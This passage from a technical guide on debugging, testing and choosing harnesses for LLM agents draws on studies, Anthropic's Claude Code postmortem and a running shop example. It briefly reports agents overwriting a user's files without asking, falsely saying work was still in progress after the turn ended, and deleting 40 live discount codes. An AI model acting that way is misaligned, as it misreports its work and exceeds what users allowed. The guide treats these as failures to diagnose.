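Hutter and Pradel used this bug to test their debugger, AgentStepper. It shows the agent's exchanges with the model and with its tools in two columns, summarizes each message in one sentence, and displays file changes alongside, so its users could see that an edit reported as successful had changed nothing. Twelve students and doctoral candidates took part. Half used AgentStepper and half read the ordinary logs in a text editor, with 12 minutes to find each of two bugs. Those with logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, and those with the debugger in 6 of 10, after the researchers excluded one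 person who already knew the agents.

The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Hutter and Pradel report it as statistically significant, but in a two-sided Fisher's exact test on the combined counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this unlikely about 7% of the time. Each person also made two attempts, so the attempts were not fully independent. On separate questions about what an agent had done, the groups scored about the same, 64% with logs and 67% with the debugger. AgentStepper also lets developers pause a live agent and edit its messages, but participants worked from recorded runs, so the study mainly tested the display. The results suggest that it is useful to show the actual changes beside the tool log, and developers can do this without adopting a new debugger.

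In the shop, the closing message and the log both report 200 deletions, but the message wrongly describes the deleted rows as "expired". The developer can only discover this by finding the rows in a backup and comparing their expiry times with the local time of the deletion.

### Replaying the run from a checkpoint

Once the developer suspects a cause, they need to test it. Rerunning the whole task is slow, and the model may take a different route and never reach the step that failed. A checkpoint saves the state of the run at a chosen point so that the developer can resume from there.

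Developers can replay a step in two ways, depending on whether they want to test the harness or the model. To test the harness, they give it the recorded model response without calling the model, and see how it handles that exact response. Chen and colleagues recommend this method for checking harness repairs, because developers don't have to wait for the model to repeat an unusual reply. To test the model, they restore the context and call the model again, perhaps with one sentence changed, to see how its response varies.

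AGDebugger can replay a run with new model calls. It saves each agent's state before every message. When a developer edits an old message, the tool restores the state saved before it and starts a new branch of the conversation, keeping the original for comparison. LangGraph offers similar checkpoints and branches. Because manual changes are hard to make at scale, the research system in *DoVer* (2025) automates the process. It chooses a small change, reruns the agent and scores its progress.

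In the second part of their study, Epperson and colleagues gave eight new participants a list of known errors in one failed run and asked them to steer the agents to the right answer within 30 minutes. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but only two succeeded. The study used tasks that this team of agents consistently failed and models that are now well out of date, so the success rate is weak evidence of how current agents would perform. More than half of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the conversation. Later edits may have had less effect because the model's context still contained many earlier messages, though two people are too few to establish this.

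Checkpoints rarely restore everything. AGDebugger returns a web-browsing agent to the same page and scroll position, but it can't restore the state of the remote website, and no checkpoint can unsend an email. Developers should therefore replay risky steps against copies or simulated tools.

For the shop, the developer loads a backup from before the deletion into a test database. They also have to set the test server's clock to 01:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, because the error depended on the time. If they replay the run on 2 December with the real clock, the sale codes will have expired, and the same faulty query will return the right rows.

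### Changing one component at a time and repeating the run

It is better to start every test from the same checkpoint and change only one thing. A developer who rewrites the prompt, upgrades the framework and switches models at once may make the error disappear without learning which change fixed it.

Suppose the captured request also contains a framework's instruction not to ask clarifying questions. The developer restores the context from just before the faulty query and runs four versions of it 20 times each. A run fails if its query selects any of the 40 live codes. The results below are invented to show the reasoning.

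| Version | Failed runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original context and model | 18 |
| Column description says that times are in Los Angeles time | 1 |
| Framework's instruction not to ask questions removed | 12 |
| Different model, original context | 3 |

The drops from 18 failures to one and to three are far too large to be due to chance. The drop from 18 to 12 is less certain, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 6%. The developer would need more runs to know whether the framework's instruction contributed. The failure under the new column description is also worth examining, because the model had the time zone and still got the query wrong.

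Repeating a test matters because the same context can produce different responses. Some providers accept a "seed", a number that makes repeated requests more likely, but not certain, to return the same result. Epperson and colleagues found that participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked or they had just been lucky.

The number of successful runs needed to confirm a repair depends on how often the original agent failed. If the unrepaired agent fails with probability f and runs are independent, it will succeed n times in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For an error that occurs half the time, five successful runs would happen by luck only 3% of the time. For an error that occurs in one run in ten, the developer needs 29 successful runs to bring that chance below 5%. A single successful replay of such an error is almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired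 agent would have succeeded nine times out of ten. Once a repair works, the developer can keep the saved checkpoint as a permanent test for later versions.

### Deciding whether the model or the harness was at fault

Users and developers often look for the repair in different places. Chen and colleagues studied 255 reports, and in 168 of them users complained about the harness or submitted a change to it. Across all 255, developers merged a change to the harness in 62, attributed the problem to the model in 39, joined the discussion without settling where the repair belonged in 116, and did not take part in 38. Users and developers directly disagreed, with users pointing to the harness and developers to the model, in only 19 reports, far fewer than the 116 that developers left unsettled.

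Most of the direct disagreements were about ignored instructions and false claims. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In another report, an agent wrote that it was still working and would return results later, although its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and a developer answered that there was little they could do except improve the model through training.

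The user has the better argument in the second case. Training might make the false message rarer, but the harness runs the loop, so it can detect that the loop has ended and could display that regardless of what the model writes. The file case is harder to judge from outside, because OpenAI had apparently tried the proposed repair and the discussion does not explain why it failed.

Replaying a recorded model response can sometimes show whether the model or the harness caused a failure. If the response is valid but the harness produces the wrong result, the harness is at fault. In one Gemini CLI report, the model wrote an acceptable note for a code change, with some words in backticks. The harness passed the note to the command shell, which treated those words as a command and dropped them from the text. The harness should have handled the backticks, even though a better model could have avoided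 them.

If the harness handled the response correctly, the developer should check whether the context contained what the model needed. If a fact or instruction was missing, the cause is whatever built the context, which may be the developer's own prompt, a framework default or a compaction summary. If the information was there and the model didn't use it, the model caused the failure, although changing the harness may still be the easier way to prevent the damage.

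Sometimes it is unclear whether the model or the harness is at fault. In another Codex report, the main agent started a helper and gave it a copy of the whole conversation, ending with a note to treat the next message as its own task. The helper ignored the note, behaved like the main agent and tried to start helpers of its own. The model didn't follow a clear instruction, but the harness had placed that instruction after a long history in which the model was the main agent. The developer could replay the run without the copied history. If the helper then did its task, it would be better to fix the harness.

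In the shop, the harness ran exactly the deletion that the model requested, so parsing and tool handling did not cause the error. The context lacked the time zone because the developer had left it out of the column description. In the invented results, a different model given the same context usually avoided the error, for example by asking which time zone the column used. Both the missing time zone and the model's failure to ask therefore contributed. The developer cannot retrain the model but can correct the description in a minute. That fixes only this column, so the next table with unlabelled times could cause the same error unless the developer also labels those times or chooses a model that asks.

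## Keeping behaviour predictable when prompts, defaults and models change

Correcting the column description fixes the shop's agent only while the model, prompt and harness stay much the same. Suppliers change all three, and a new version can bring back an old error or introduce another. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for weeks that the tool had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes the company had made.

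### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code sends the model an effort level with each request. A higher level allows more reasoning and generally gives better output, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because some users waited so long that the screen appeared frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

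The second change concerned the model's earlier reasoning, which the harness normally sends back on every turn so that the model has the reasons for its edits. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, but the cached text expires when a session sits idle. From 26 March, the harness was meant to drop old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made it also drop all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message during a tool call, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work. It still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

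The third change came with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed it on 20 April. Anthropic does not explain why the instruction hurt performance. Text between tool calls stays in the context, so shorter notes may have left the model with less to work from later.

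Developers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems, because the model had not changed. The harness controlled the effort level, which reasoning was sent back, and the system prompt, all of which these developers handle in their own code. The changes did affect developers who used the Claude Agent SDK.

### Why the decline looked random

The three changes affected different people at different times.

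| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Lower effort | Users who kept the default |
| 26 March–7 April | Lower effort, repeated loss of reasoning | Users who kept the default, and anyone who resumed an idle session |
| 7–10 April | Repeated loss of reasoning | Anyone who resumed an idle session |
| 10–16 April | None | Nobody |
| 16–20 April | Brevity instruction | Potentially all users of the affected models |

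A user who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Another user, who kept the default and left a session idle, could have had two problems at once, then none for a week, then a third. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

The dates probably varied between users too, because Claude Code downloads updates in the background but applies them only after a restart, according to Anthropic's installation guide. People who kept sessions open for days were especially exposed to the reasoning bug, and they may also have been the last to receive the fix.

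Users' measurements were hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, in which the agent shifted from researching first towards editing first, with less reasoning. But Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed out in a comment posted as bcherny that a setting in the tool kept raw reasoning out of locally stored transcripts. Anyone analysing those transcripts could therefore mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

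### Why staff and tests missed the causes

Anthropic's tests detected the effect of lower effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The reasoning bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. One experiment ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the tool displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when testers used the public version.

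In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reported routinely using the idle sessions that Anthropic described as a "corner case". He had 11 open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones. He may be unusual, but a test suite that only starts new sessions could not have found this bug.

The brevity instruction passed the first set of tests because they did not cover the work it harmed. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised to have more staff use the exact public version and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality. When given the other relevant repositories, its code-review tool found the reasoning bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6, so Anthropic is adding support for that extra context.

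### How many runs reveal a three-point fall

Suppose an agent passes 70% of its tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 67%. The developer wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real fall of this size 80% of the time. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. If the runs are independent, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760 runs.

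The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two pass rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs. At an assumed 50 cents a run, testing both versions would cost $3,760.

With 50 runs of each version, the test would report a difference about 6% of the time, barely more often than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code. A day's score must move by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant, and a week's score, from 350 tasks, by 4.8 points. The brevity instruction lasted four days, or about 200 of the tracker's runs, so the tracker could not have distinguished a three-point fall from random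 variation.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose result changes. If the new version is equally good, a changed result is as likely to be better as worse. The number of tasks needed to detect a three-point fall is about (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / 0.03², where f is the share of tasks whose result changes. That is about 1,740 tasks if 20% change and about 870 if 10% change. With 1,740 tasks, a three-point fall might appear as 200 tasks that got worse and 148 that improved. Chance alone would produce such a large imbalance less than 1% of the time.

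Pairing helps less when chance plays a larger part in each result, and it doesn't help at all if every task is equally hard. About 43% of the tasks would then change result between the two versions, and the developer would again need about 3,760 tasks. Repeating each task and comparing the averages reduces this noise. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), answering each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Near-copies of a task add less information than distinct tasks. In one reading test, the margin of error tripled when Miller accounted for several questions being about the same passage.

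Kübler and colleagues also found that 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark never changed result over ten slightly randomised runs. Removing them cut the benchmark almost in half, and the remaining questions still captured 86% of the changed results in one comparison and 89% in another. This method suits small adjustments to a model. But a new prompt can make an agent fail a task it has always passed, such as leaving tonight's sale codes alone, so the shop's developer should keep such tasks in the suite.

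A stable average score can hide serious regressions on individual tasks. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a revision to the test harness for a video model raised accuracy by 2.6 points but changed the outcome labels of 214 of 506 tests, and 16 tests began failing every time. *CASPER* (2026) recommends checking groups of related tasks, because single results are too noisy and the overall average is too coarse. For the shop, one group could contain every task that deletes something.

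A small test that finds no significant difference has not shown that an update is safe. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore rates each update as pass, fail or inconclusive, and an update passes only if the test had enough power to detect a decline large enough to matter. Most small test suites lack the power to detect a three-point fall, so their verdict on one should be "inconclusive".

### Pinning the model, prompt and harness

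Small declines are hard to detect, so a tool maker should avoid unplanned changes by pinning the model, prompt and harness, which means fixing their exact versions and changing them only deliberately. The maker should store all three version numbers with every run.

Claude Code users can install a specific version, turn off updates or follow a "stable" channel, which Anthropic says is typically about a week old and skips releases with major regressions. A week's delay could have spared users the brevity instruction. It would only have postponed the other two changes, unless Anthropic had skipped those releases, and the fixes would also have arrived a week late.

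A pinned version of a program may still behave differently from one day to the next if it fetches feature flags, which are switches the supplier can change remotely. Claude Code's changelog for November lists a new setting that stops the program fetching them (Anthropic, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic moved users who had chosen the model Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, immediately on some plans, and published a command for switching back. Even when Kübler and colleagues ran an identical model twice with the same command, 1.3% of results changed, though accuracy did not fall significantly.

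The main drawback of pinning is that users go without security fixes and improvements until somebody tests and adopts a newer version. Old versions also become unavailable eventually, so a developer who pins one can delay the change but must eventually make it. Switching off feature flags may also cause Claude Code to ask about or refuse actions that it can't check with Anthropic's server when it is in the mode where a model reviews each action in place of the user.

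### Showing settings and announcing changes

A tool can show the model, effort level and version on screen with little downside beyond the space they take up. Anthropic announced the lower effort level in a dialog inside Claude Code and later added start-up notices and a visible selector, but most users kept the medium setting. Displaying a setting helps people who pay attention to it, but the maker still has to choose a good default for everyone else.

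In *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs*, Maier (2026) objects that the seller invisibly reduced the performance of a product people had already bought. Maier overlooks the dialog in calling the change invisible. The objection to reducing performance after the sale is stronger, especially since an Anthropic maintainer had written that the company tries to avoid "changing settings on users' behalf". A maker could apply a new default only to new users and ask existing ones to choose, but it would then have to support both settings for longer.

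System prompts are harder for users to check. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked Anthropic to at least tell people when the prompt changes. Another user reported that the brevity instruction was still there after its removal had been announced. That is a single report, but users could check for themselves if the tool displayed the prompt's version and text.

A useful announcement gives the old value, the new value, the likely effect and the way to switch back. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* states the new default effort level and explains when to use the others. Announcements are easy to miss, though. The move to Fable 5.2 was one of nearly 30 changelog entries for that day. If a change affects a user's saved choice, the tool should also show a notice when the user next opens it.

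### Releasing one change at a time, with a way back

In a staged release, the supplier gives a change to a small share of users and widens it only if results hold up. This takes time, and users have different versions in the meantime, which made the complaints about Claude Code confusing. It also needs many runs. A supplier with millions of sessions can detect a three-point fall by testing the change on 1% of them. A team that runs 200 tasks a month would need 19 months to collect 3,760 runs of one version, so its staged releases can reveal only large failures.

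Testing each change separately requires more tests, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests 20 harmless prompt lines at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this. Separate tests can also miss problems caused by combinations of changes. Anthropic reports that the brevity instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the complete release also needs to be tested.

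The maker also needs to keep the previous version working and practise returning to it. *Codex CLI Release Channels and Version Management* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex has no built-in rollback command, so users have to reinstall an older version. The older version may not fully read conversations saved by the newer one, and going back does not undo anything the agent did in the meantime, such as deleting 40 live discount codes.

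### When the supplier does not allow pinning

A developer who can't pin the supplier's version can set every available option explicitly, including the effort level, so that a new default has no effect. They can also call the API with their own prompt and harness, which would have avoided all three of Anthropic's changes. They would then have to maintain that code themselves. Neither step protects against a change to the model itself.

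To detect such a change, the developer needs a fixed set of test tasks and a stored result for each, because the old version may no longer be available for comparison. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a small set that covers the main jobs and past failures whenever the model, prompt or document search changes. If the supplier doesn't announce changes, the developer has to run the tests on a schedule. Private tasks are better than public benchmarks because they are closer to the developer's own work. They also avoid the risk, raised by Maier, that a supplier could recognise benchmark questions and give them more effort than ordinary requests, though he offers no evidence that any supplier does so.

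The shop's test suite should include the checkpoint that the developer saved while tracing the error, with the same clock setting. If the agent starts selecting live codes for deletion again, the developer can withdraw its permission to delete and let it only list the codes it would delete, until a corrected prompt or another model passes the test.

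## Choosing between direct model calls, a framework and a ready-made harness

A developer can write the agent loop and call the model's API directly, build the loop from a framework's parts, or add tools to a supplier's ready-made harness. Anthropic's guide and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* both advise checking first whether ordinary code would do the job. For example, a shop can remove expired discount codes every night with one correct query. It needs a model only for requests that nobody scripted in advance, such as "get rid of the codes that hardly anyone used in spring".

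### Calling the model directly

Anthropic recommends starting with direct model calls because many agent designs take only a few lines of code and frameworks can make it tempting to add unnecessary complexity. Dex Horthy's *12 Factor Agents* (2025) presents similar advice as twelve rules. In Horthy's agent loop, a "switch statement" selects the action for each kind of model reply.

Three of the rules are about ownership. Developers should own the prompt by keeping its full text in their own project, where they can test and edit every word. They should own the context, so that they can remove an error message once the agent has dealt with it, or filter out private data. They should also own the control flow, the code that decides what happens after each reply. In Horthy's sample code, a request to read a list of open issues runs immediately. For a request to create a new issue, the code saves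 the run, leaves the loop and waits for a person's approval.

Under this design, a tool call only describes what to do, and the developer's code determines how to do it. In the shop, the model could reply "remove expired codes", and a tested function that treats the column as Los Angeles time could select the rows. The model would never write the comparison that matched 40 live codes. A developer could put the same function behind a tool in any framework, but writing the switch statement forces the developer to decide, for each operation, how much to leave to the model.

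Horthy's evidence is his own experience and his conversations with other builders, most of whom had written their own code. He gives no failure rates, and he calls one rule the pitch for his company, HumanLayer. At least one of his claims is out of date. He wrote that agents get hopelessly lost after 10 to 20 turns, but in *What Does a Harness Buy?* one model took about 141 steps per task in a very simple harness and still solved 22 of 45 hard coding tasks. He also doesn't reject frameworks altogether. AI Engineer's summary of his 2025 talk describes the guide as a wish list for tools that keep development fast while exposing the prompts, state, context and control flow.

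### What a framework saves the developer from building

The loop is short, but a live product needs a lot of code around it. Chase lists saved conversations, memory that lasts between conversations, pauses for human approval, streaming (showing results on screen as they arrive), recovery from crashes, and a way to inspect a run and restart it from an earlier step. He concedes that some of these are easy to build, and that a developer who doesn't need them all may not need a framework.

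Crash recovery is one of the harder problems. If the server fails during a refund, the restarted program finds a request with no response and can't safely repeat or skip it without knowing whether the refund went through. The developer has to save each request before it runs and give it a unique number so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. A framework can save the requests, but the payment service still has to check the number.

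Chase recommends building convenient agent classes on a lower-level framework. His example is Keras, which makes neural networks easier to build and is itself built on a lower-level library.

In its guide, OpenAI objects to frameworks that make developers draw the agent's work as a graph and define every branch and loop in advance. It argues that this becomes cumbersome as the work gets more complex, and that developers often have to learn a specialised language. OpenAI presents its own Agents SDK as more flexible because developers write ordinary code. Chase replied that the steps in a LangGraph graph are ordinary Python or TypeScript functions, and that the program can choose the path between them as it runs. He thought OpenAI had confused how a developer writes the control flow with whether the code or the model chooses the next step.

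Chase is right about the confusion, since a graph with only two steps, one that calls the model and one that runs tools, can express the whole agent loop. But he also claimed, without offering a measurement, that the Agents SDK can do only 10% of what LangGraph can. OpenAI's complaint about learning a new vocabulary is still partly valid for a job as small as the shop's. OpenAI was also promoting its own product, although its guide says that developers can use another library or build from scratch.

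### Adopting a finished harness

The argument for a ready-made harness is that its supplier has already solved many of these problems in a product that people use heavily every day. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) explains that the company built Claude Code for programming, then began using the same harness for research, video creation and note-taking. Developers who adopt the harness get file search, a command shell, automatic compaction and subagents. In Anthropic's example, an email assistant runs several subagents in parallel to search a user's messages, and each returns only the relevant extracts.

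OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) adds a security argument for using the SDK. The SDK can run the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, while keeping the harness and its passwords outside. If the sandbox fails, the harness can restore the agent's state in a new one. A small team building this itself could easily make mistakes. OpenAI also quotes an engineer at the insurer Oscar Health, who credits the SDK with making an agent for clinical records reliable enough to use but gives no figures. OpenAI acknowledges in the same announcement that model suppliers' SDKs "often lack enough visibility into the harness", and that services which run the agent for the developer restrict where it runs and how it reaches sensitive data.

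Chase has moved towards finished harnesses too. In 2025 he doubted that ready-made agent classes were good enough for reliable agents "yet (and maybe ever)". In a later interview with VentureBeat, he promoted Deep Agents and said developers had used graphs and chains because earlier models could not run reliably in a loop. He now sees harnesses giving the model more control over what stays in its context. That may suit a task with 200 steps, but he had previously wanted developers to control that decision.

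A ready-made harness would give the shop's agent far more than it needs. The agent has to read and change one database, and a command shell might give it a second way to delete rows, so the developer would have to remove the shell. The developer would also receive the supplier's changes to prompts and defaults, as users of the Claude Agent SDK did in spring 2026. Anthropic's own advice about hidden prompts also applies here, since *Building Effective AI Agents* lists the Claude Agent SDK first among its frameworks.

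### How much the harness changes the results

OpenAI argues that its harness improves reliability by matching the way its models work best. Some published gaps between harnesses are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding harness and 34% in a general-purpose one. However, different teams built those harnesses with different budgets, so the comparison doesn't show which component mattered.

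*OfficePrism* (2026) compared ten models on office tasks in five harnesses, each with two sets of tools. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 percentage points, with a range of 3.5 to 15.4. Chance probably accounts for part of these gaps. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of five identical harnesses would still differ by about 3.5 points on average.

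The retail customer-service tasks in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) are the closest to the shop's. GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 10 of 15 with structured tool calls and 6 with ReAct, a format in which the model writes out its reasoning and next action. The two newer models also did worse with ReAct. But repeating a run could change the score by two tasks, so 15 tasks are too few to measure the effect well.

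*What Does a Harness Buy?* provides better evidence because it repeated many of its runs. One of its three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, has a single shell tool and no compaction, so it resembles a loop that a developer might write with direct calls. The table shows the percentage of coding tasks that each model solved in the larger of the paper's two task sets. Where a cell has two figures, the second comes from an unchanged rerun.

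| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and the minimal harness differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On a separate set of 45 harder tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the original harness, while changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 directly tests the suppliers' argument, because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. It scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in the other harnesses, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there was no such lead on the harder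 tasks.

The exceptions show that a developer who writes their own loop has to handle replies that hit the length limit and runs that outgrow the context. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. In the minimal harness, 11 of the same model's 45 runs on the harder tasks outgrew the context, though the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too.

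Cost varied more than success rate. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With other models, the cost difference was under 10%. These results give little reason to accept a hidden layer in the hope of a better success rate. They come mostly from coding, though, and the shop's developer would still have to compare harnesses on their own tasks.

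### What teams use and where they get stuck

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use. Seventeen had written their own implementation with direct API calls, because they wanted to connect the agent closely to their own systems, found the basic loop simple to write, or had security rules that banned certain outside libraries. Two teams had moved from a framework to their own code. In the accompanying survey, however, 61% of respondents with deployed agents used a framework.

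The interviews began with large technology companies in the researchers' own network, and such companies can spare engineers to build and maintain a harness. A company with one developer may reasonably choose differently. The study also ended in November 2025, before many current harnesses existed.

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that arise later in development. They collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub, identified ten widely used frameworks, and analysed 11,910 discussions from projects connected with them. More than 78% of developers in the relevant discussions said AutoGen and LangChain made prototypes quick to build. About 42% complained that LangChain's nested layers slowed them down when they needed something complex or unusual, and one described going through seven layers of code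 to make a single change.

The same two frameworks were the hardest to maintain. AutoGen's move from version 0.2 to 0.4 brought an incompatible design and split its community across several packages. LangChain projects broke when the framework adopted a new version of Pydantic, a library that checks the format of data. Wang and colleagues found that 23.53% of technical obstacles involved versions. In their introduction, they write that version problems affect over 23% of projects, which is a different measure because one project may report ten obstacles and another none.

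Like issue trackers, these discussions show which problems exist and how they happen, but not how often. Popularity also distorts the counts. LangChain had 6,006 discussions and AutoGen 988, but GitHub listed about 272,000 projects that depended on LangChain and 3,900 that depended on AutoGen. AutoGen therefore had about 11 times as many discussions per dependent project, though neither the totals nor the per-project figures are failure rates. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to summarise and classify the discussions, and they covered only open-source projects. Agents built without a framework can also break when a supplier updates its API.

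### Five tests for a candidate

The shop's developer can learn more by building a small version of the agent with each candidate and running five tests on a copy of the database. The first two tests need little more than a logging proxy, so the developer can use them to rule out a candidate before spending much time on it.

1. **Print the final context.** The developer captures the request that leads to the database query. It should contain the shopkeeper's message, the tool descriptions and the corrected note about the time zone, and the developer should be able to account for everything else. This can take a while. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions came to 16,600 tokens (word fragments) in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, against 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Over the shop's four calls, that is about 66,000 tokens of standing text instead of 3,200. Length alone is no reason to reject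 a framework. If the developer can't obtain the text at all, they should reject it, because they could not have traced the original error.

2. **Count the model calls per request.** The job should take four, and the developer needs an explanation for any others, such as a retry, a summary or a subagent. They should also use the proxy to return one malformed reply and check that the retry appears in the trace. A limit on steps may not cover everything, since the limits in *What Does a Harness Buy?* applied only to the main conversation and left out subagents' calls. Extra model calls mostly cost time and money. A framework that automatically repeats tool calls that change data, with no way to turn this off, is unsuitable.

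3. **Replace the prompt.** The developer writes a short prompt that tells the agent to ask when a time zone is unclear, then captures the request again. Some added text may be harmless. The developer should rule the framework out if it keeps an instruction that contradicts theirs, such as one against asking questions, and they can't remove it.

4. **Stop and resume a run.** Horthy's most frequent request to framework makers is a way to pause after the model has chosen a tool and before the tool runs. Without it, he writes, developers must keep the waiting run in memory and start again if the program stops, limit the agent to low-risk work, or let it act and hope for the best. The shop's developer pauses the agent when it requests the deletion, shuts the program down, restarts it and only then makes the decision. They do this once with a refusal and once with approval for only the 160 expired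 codes, and check the database each time. A framework fails if the deletion runs before the pause, or if the restart loses or alters the request.

5. **Remove one layer without a rewrite.** The developer replaces the framework's agent class with its lower-level interface or with direct calls. The database functions, the prompt and the test tasks should need little or no change. If they exist only in a format that the framework can read, the developer depends on its maker to keep it going. OpenAI's *Agent Builder*, a tool for assembling agents visually, now appears under "Legacy APIs" in the company's documentation. Users can download their work as code for the Agents SDK, which gets them out of the visual tool but leaves them on another OpenAI layer.

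A throwaway prototype may not need to pass the fifth test, but an agent that deletes live data must pass the first and fourth. The shop's agent needs four model calls and a couple of database tools, so its developer would probably do best to start with direct calls. The hardest part to build would be an approval that survives a restart. If that proves too much work, the developer would have a good reason to adopt a framework that passes the fourth test. A ready-made harness would be more attractive if the shopkeeper also wanted the agent to edit spreadsheets and product files.

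## Deciding what the agent may do before it asks

Once the harness can pause for approval, the developer must choose which actions trigger the pause. An agent that never asks can delete 40 live codes, but asking about every query wastes the shopkeeper's time. Interface designers were debating how much to hand over to software long before language models could run tools.

### Direct manipulation and delegation

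*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two 1997 conference debates on this question between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect of each small action immediately and can reverse it. He argued that people who feel in control will take responsibility for their decisions. In one example, a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases showed unexpected lines of dots, which turned out to be drug arrests on a single day in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern. In the shop, direct manipulation could be a table of codes with expiry times and tick boxes, where the shopkeeper might spot tonight's sale codes.

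Maes argued that people had too much information and too many tasks to handle everything themselves. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface. Her group's Kasbah agents traded second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could ask for $12, set a minimum of $9 and allow two months for the sale, and the agent negotiated within those limits. Maes was willing to give up control over details, but she insisted that users "must never feel out of control".

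Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath a predictable interface. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she worked on problems where errors did little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman warned that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off, even when it could help. Their answers don't settle what an agent should do when a job is worth delegating but a mistake would do serious harm.

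### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the choice between acting and asking as a calculation. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment.

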